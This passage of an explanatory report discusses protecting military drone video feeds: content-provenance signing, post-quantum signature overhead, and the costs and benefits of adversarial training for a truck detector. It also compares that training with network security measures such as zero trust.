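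| C2PA 2.3 | Added live streams in December 2025 |
| ONVIF Media Signing | Release candidate, with the final version due at the end of 2026 |

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* covers the phone and the Sony camera. Canon (2026) announced its system for Europe, the Middle East and Africa first. SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality*, a company blog, reports the addition of live streams. Of these methods, ONVIF's is the closest to what a surveillance drone needs because it signs live H.264 and H.265 video and ties the signature to each frame.

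Few signed pictures reach the public. For its survey *C2PA content credentials*, the news-industry standards body IPTC checked 6,845 images, mostly from news sites, between May and July 2026. Only 15 (0.22 percent) had C2PA records, and four of those were on IPTC's own site. OpenAI, IPTC, Adobe or Canva had signed each one, so none carried a camera maker's signature. One image had changed after signing, which IPTC says typically happens when a delivery network re-encodes a file.

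These numbers are weak evidence about military networks, where one organisation may control the camera, the servers and the screens. That organisation could require signatures everywhere and reject unsigned video. This isn't possible on the public web, and the NSA guidance warns readers not to distrust a picture just because it has no record. The same guidance calls for defence companies and operators of national security systems to adopt such records. It also cautions that a record can establish only who vouches for a picture, not that the picture is true.

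### Changing to new signatures

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any algorithm, but said the newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. There is no known link to military video.

Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of national security systems to move to those standards faster (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). For video, the main practical difference is signature size. The table compares ECDSA, the older type of signature, with ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of a post-quantum signature standard, on a 4 Mbps link.

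| Signature | Size | Share of link, one per second | Share of link, one per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, 384-bit | 96 bytes | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 0.9% | 28% |

Signing every frame with ML-DSA-87 would use more than a quarter of the link's capacity, so drones will probably sign longer blocks and use MACs for quick checks. Weir suggests an upper limit of 2,000 bytes for each block of integrity data, which is too small for a signature from any version of ML-DSA.

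### Training a model to resist small changes

If an intruder gets past these checks, a tougher model might still find the truck. The usual method is adversarial training. For each training picture, the computer looks for the small change that does the most damage, then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway. With θ for the model's parameters, the aim is to

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

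The inner part is the attacker's problem described at the start of this report, and the outer part is ordinary training. If the search for each change takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as it would without the search.

Progress has been slow. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) reported what was then a record on CIFAR-10, the picture set from the RAND test. Its model classified about 94 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, but only about 74 percent when an attacker could move each value by up to 8 grey levels. The best undefended models classify more than 99 percent of the unaltered pictures correctly. A military detector would probably do worse than these figures, because aerial video of small vehicles is much harder to classify than CIFAR-10.

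Defences often make a model less accurate on ordinary pictures. Gilmer and colleagues cited eleven papers whose defences increased errors on unaltered test pictures. They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model makes a mistake anyway. A defended model that makes more ordinary errors is more vulnerable to this. An army that hardens its detector might therefore miss more trucks when nobody is altering its feed.

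Resistance to small changes also gives little protection against large ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested a leading defence for handwritten digit recognition, meant to withstand changes of up to 30 percent of the brightness scale. When an attacker could change the background freely but had to leave the digit clearly readable, the defended model got every picture wrong. An intruder who can write to the feed can alter the ground around a truck just as freely.

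### How often would an attacker have to be present?

Whether hardening is worth its cost depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that a defended model loses c percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures and gains g points on attacked ones, and that a fraction p of all pictures are attacked ones. The defended model makes fewer errors overall when

p × g > (1 − p) × c, or p > c/(c + g)

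Gilmer and colleagues reproduced an example from a 2018 paper by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, comparing an undefended classifier with one that used adversarial logit pairing (ALP). ALP is a form of adversarial training that also pushes the model to give similar outputs for the original and altered versions of a picture. The ALP model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time and used the kind of bounded attack in the test. That threshold implies that the model gained about 13 points of accuracy on attacked pictures for each point it lost on ordinary ones.

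A third model, which used adversarial training without the pairing, was more accurate than ALP on ordinary pictures and withstood attacks better than the undefended model, but at every attack rate one of the other two did better overall.

Even 7.1 percent was too favourable to the defence. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye soon used a stronger attack to cut an ALP model's accuracy to 0.6 percent (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018). If g is close to zero, the defended model is almost never worth choosing. Overstated results were common at the time, and Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that later tests had shown to be weaker than their inventors reported.

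For a military detector, 7.1 percent would be a very high rate. If it screens 1,000 feeds and an intruder perturbs one of them all year, p is 0.1 percent. But the formula treats all errors as equally costly, and an intruder will choose to hide the trucks that matter most. If missing one of those costs w times as much as an ordinary error, the condition becomes

p > c/(c + w × g)

If g is 13 times c and w is 100, the break-even rate falls to about 0.08 percent, so one compromised feed in 1,000 is enough to justify the defence. The answer therefore depends heavily on w, which commanders would have to estimate, and on whether the gain g is real. Only attacks with small perturbations count towards p, because an intruder who replaces the picture gets the same result from either model.

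Goodfellow, a co-author of both papers, disagreed with judging a model mainly by how many errors it makes. He thought it also mattered whether an attacker could easily find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. A detector that misses trucks at random is less dangerous than one that misses every truck whenever an intruder adds the same pattern, even if both miss the same number of trucks.

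### Securing the network or hardening the model

The fullest official advice comes from *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a US National Academies report for the Air Force. It calls strong cyber defence "the first line of defense" against many and probably most adversarial attacks, and recommends that the Air Force apply zero trust to all its AI systems. A zero-trust system keeps checking the identity and permissions of every user, device and program, even those already inside the network. At the time, the Pentagon was applying this approach only to its enterprise systems.

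The National Academies also found that attacks needing full access to a model are unlikely to be practical against the Air Force's normal protections. That is less reassuring if an intruder has already got past those protections, although access to a feed doesn't automatically give access to the model. Keeping the feed and the model on separate parts of the network would force the intruder to build a substitute model. Perturbations designed on a substitute may be less effective, since TNO's patterns lost most of their effect on detectors they weren't made for. Separation is less useful against an intruder who replaces the feed, because replaying old footage requires no knowledge of the model.

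*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* similarly favours ordinary security measures. It advises organisations to check the signatures on model files before using them, so that an intruder can't swap in a corrupted model unnoticed.

Hardening is arguably worth adding as a second layer. The National Academies note that an attack built on an accessible model may transfer to a protected one, and they suggest adversarial training against weaknesses that the Air Force's own test attackers discover. But they also find that such defences don't work against new kinds of attack, and that researchers don't understand the trade-off with performance even on standard test images. They recommend that the Air Force fund research into that trade-off and develop defences against both known and new attacks.

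In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) summarised a workshop at which security and AI specialists took a similar position. Repairing a flaw in a model may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at ordinary work, and may not be possible. They nonetheless warned that the many ordinary software flaws in AI systems shouldn't distract developers from flaws in the models. They expected organisations to leave some flawed models in use and limit the harm by other means.

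Newer official guidance has focused on the data. In 2025, the NSA and its partners recommended combining provenance records, education, policy and detection. The NSA's December 2026 advice concerned encryption. None of these measures requires changing the model.

Small perturbations can also be useful for testing a model without training it to resist them. A defender choosing between two detectors with similar ordinary accuracy could measure how large a change each one withstands before it misses the truck. This test takes some computing time but does not reduce accuracy, and a detector that fails when pixels change by 2 grey levels may also have trouble with dust or a worn sensor. The test is weak evidence of safety, however, because a detector that withstands changes of 8 levels may still fail when an intruder changes the background.

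For most armies, the risk of an altered feed probably doesn't justify adversarial training by itself. An intruder who can perturb the detector's input after the signature check can usually also replay old footage or edit out a truck, and adversarial training doesn't help against either. It makes more sense for a detector that also faces camouflage or printed patterns, if the training covers those as well as changes of a few grey levels.
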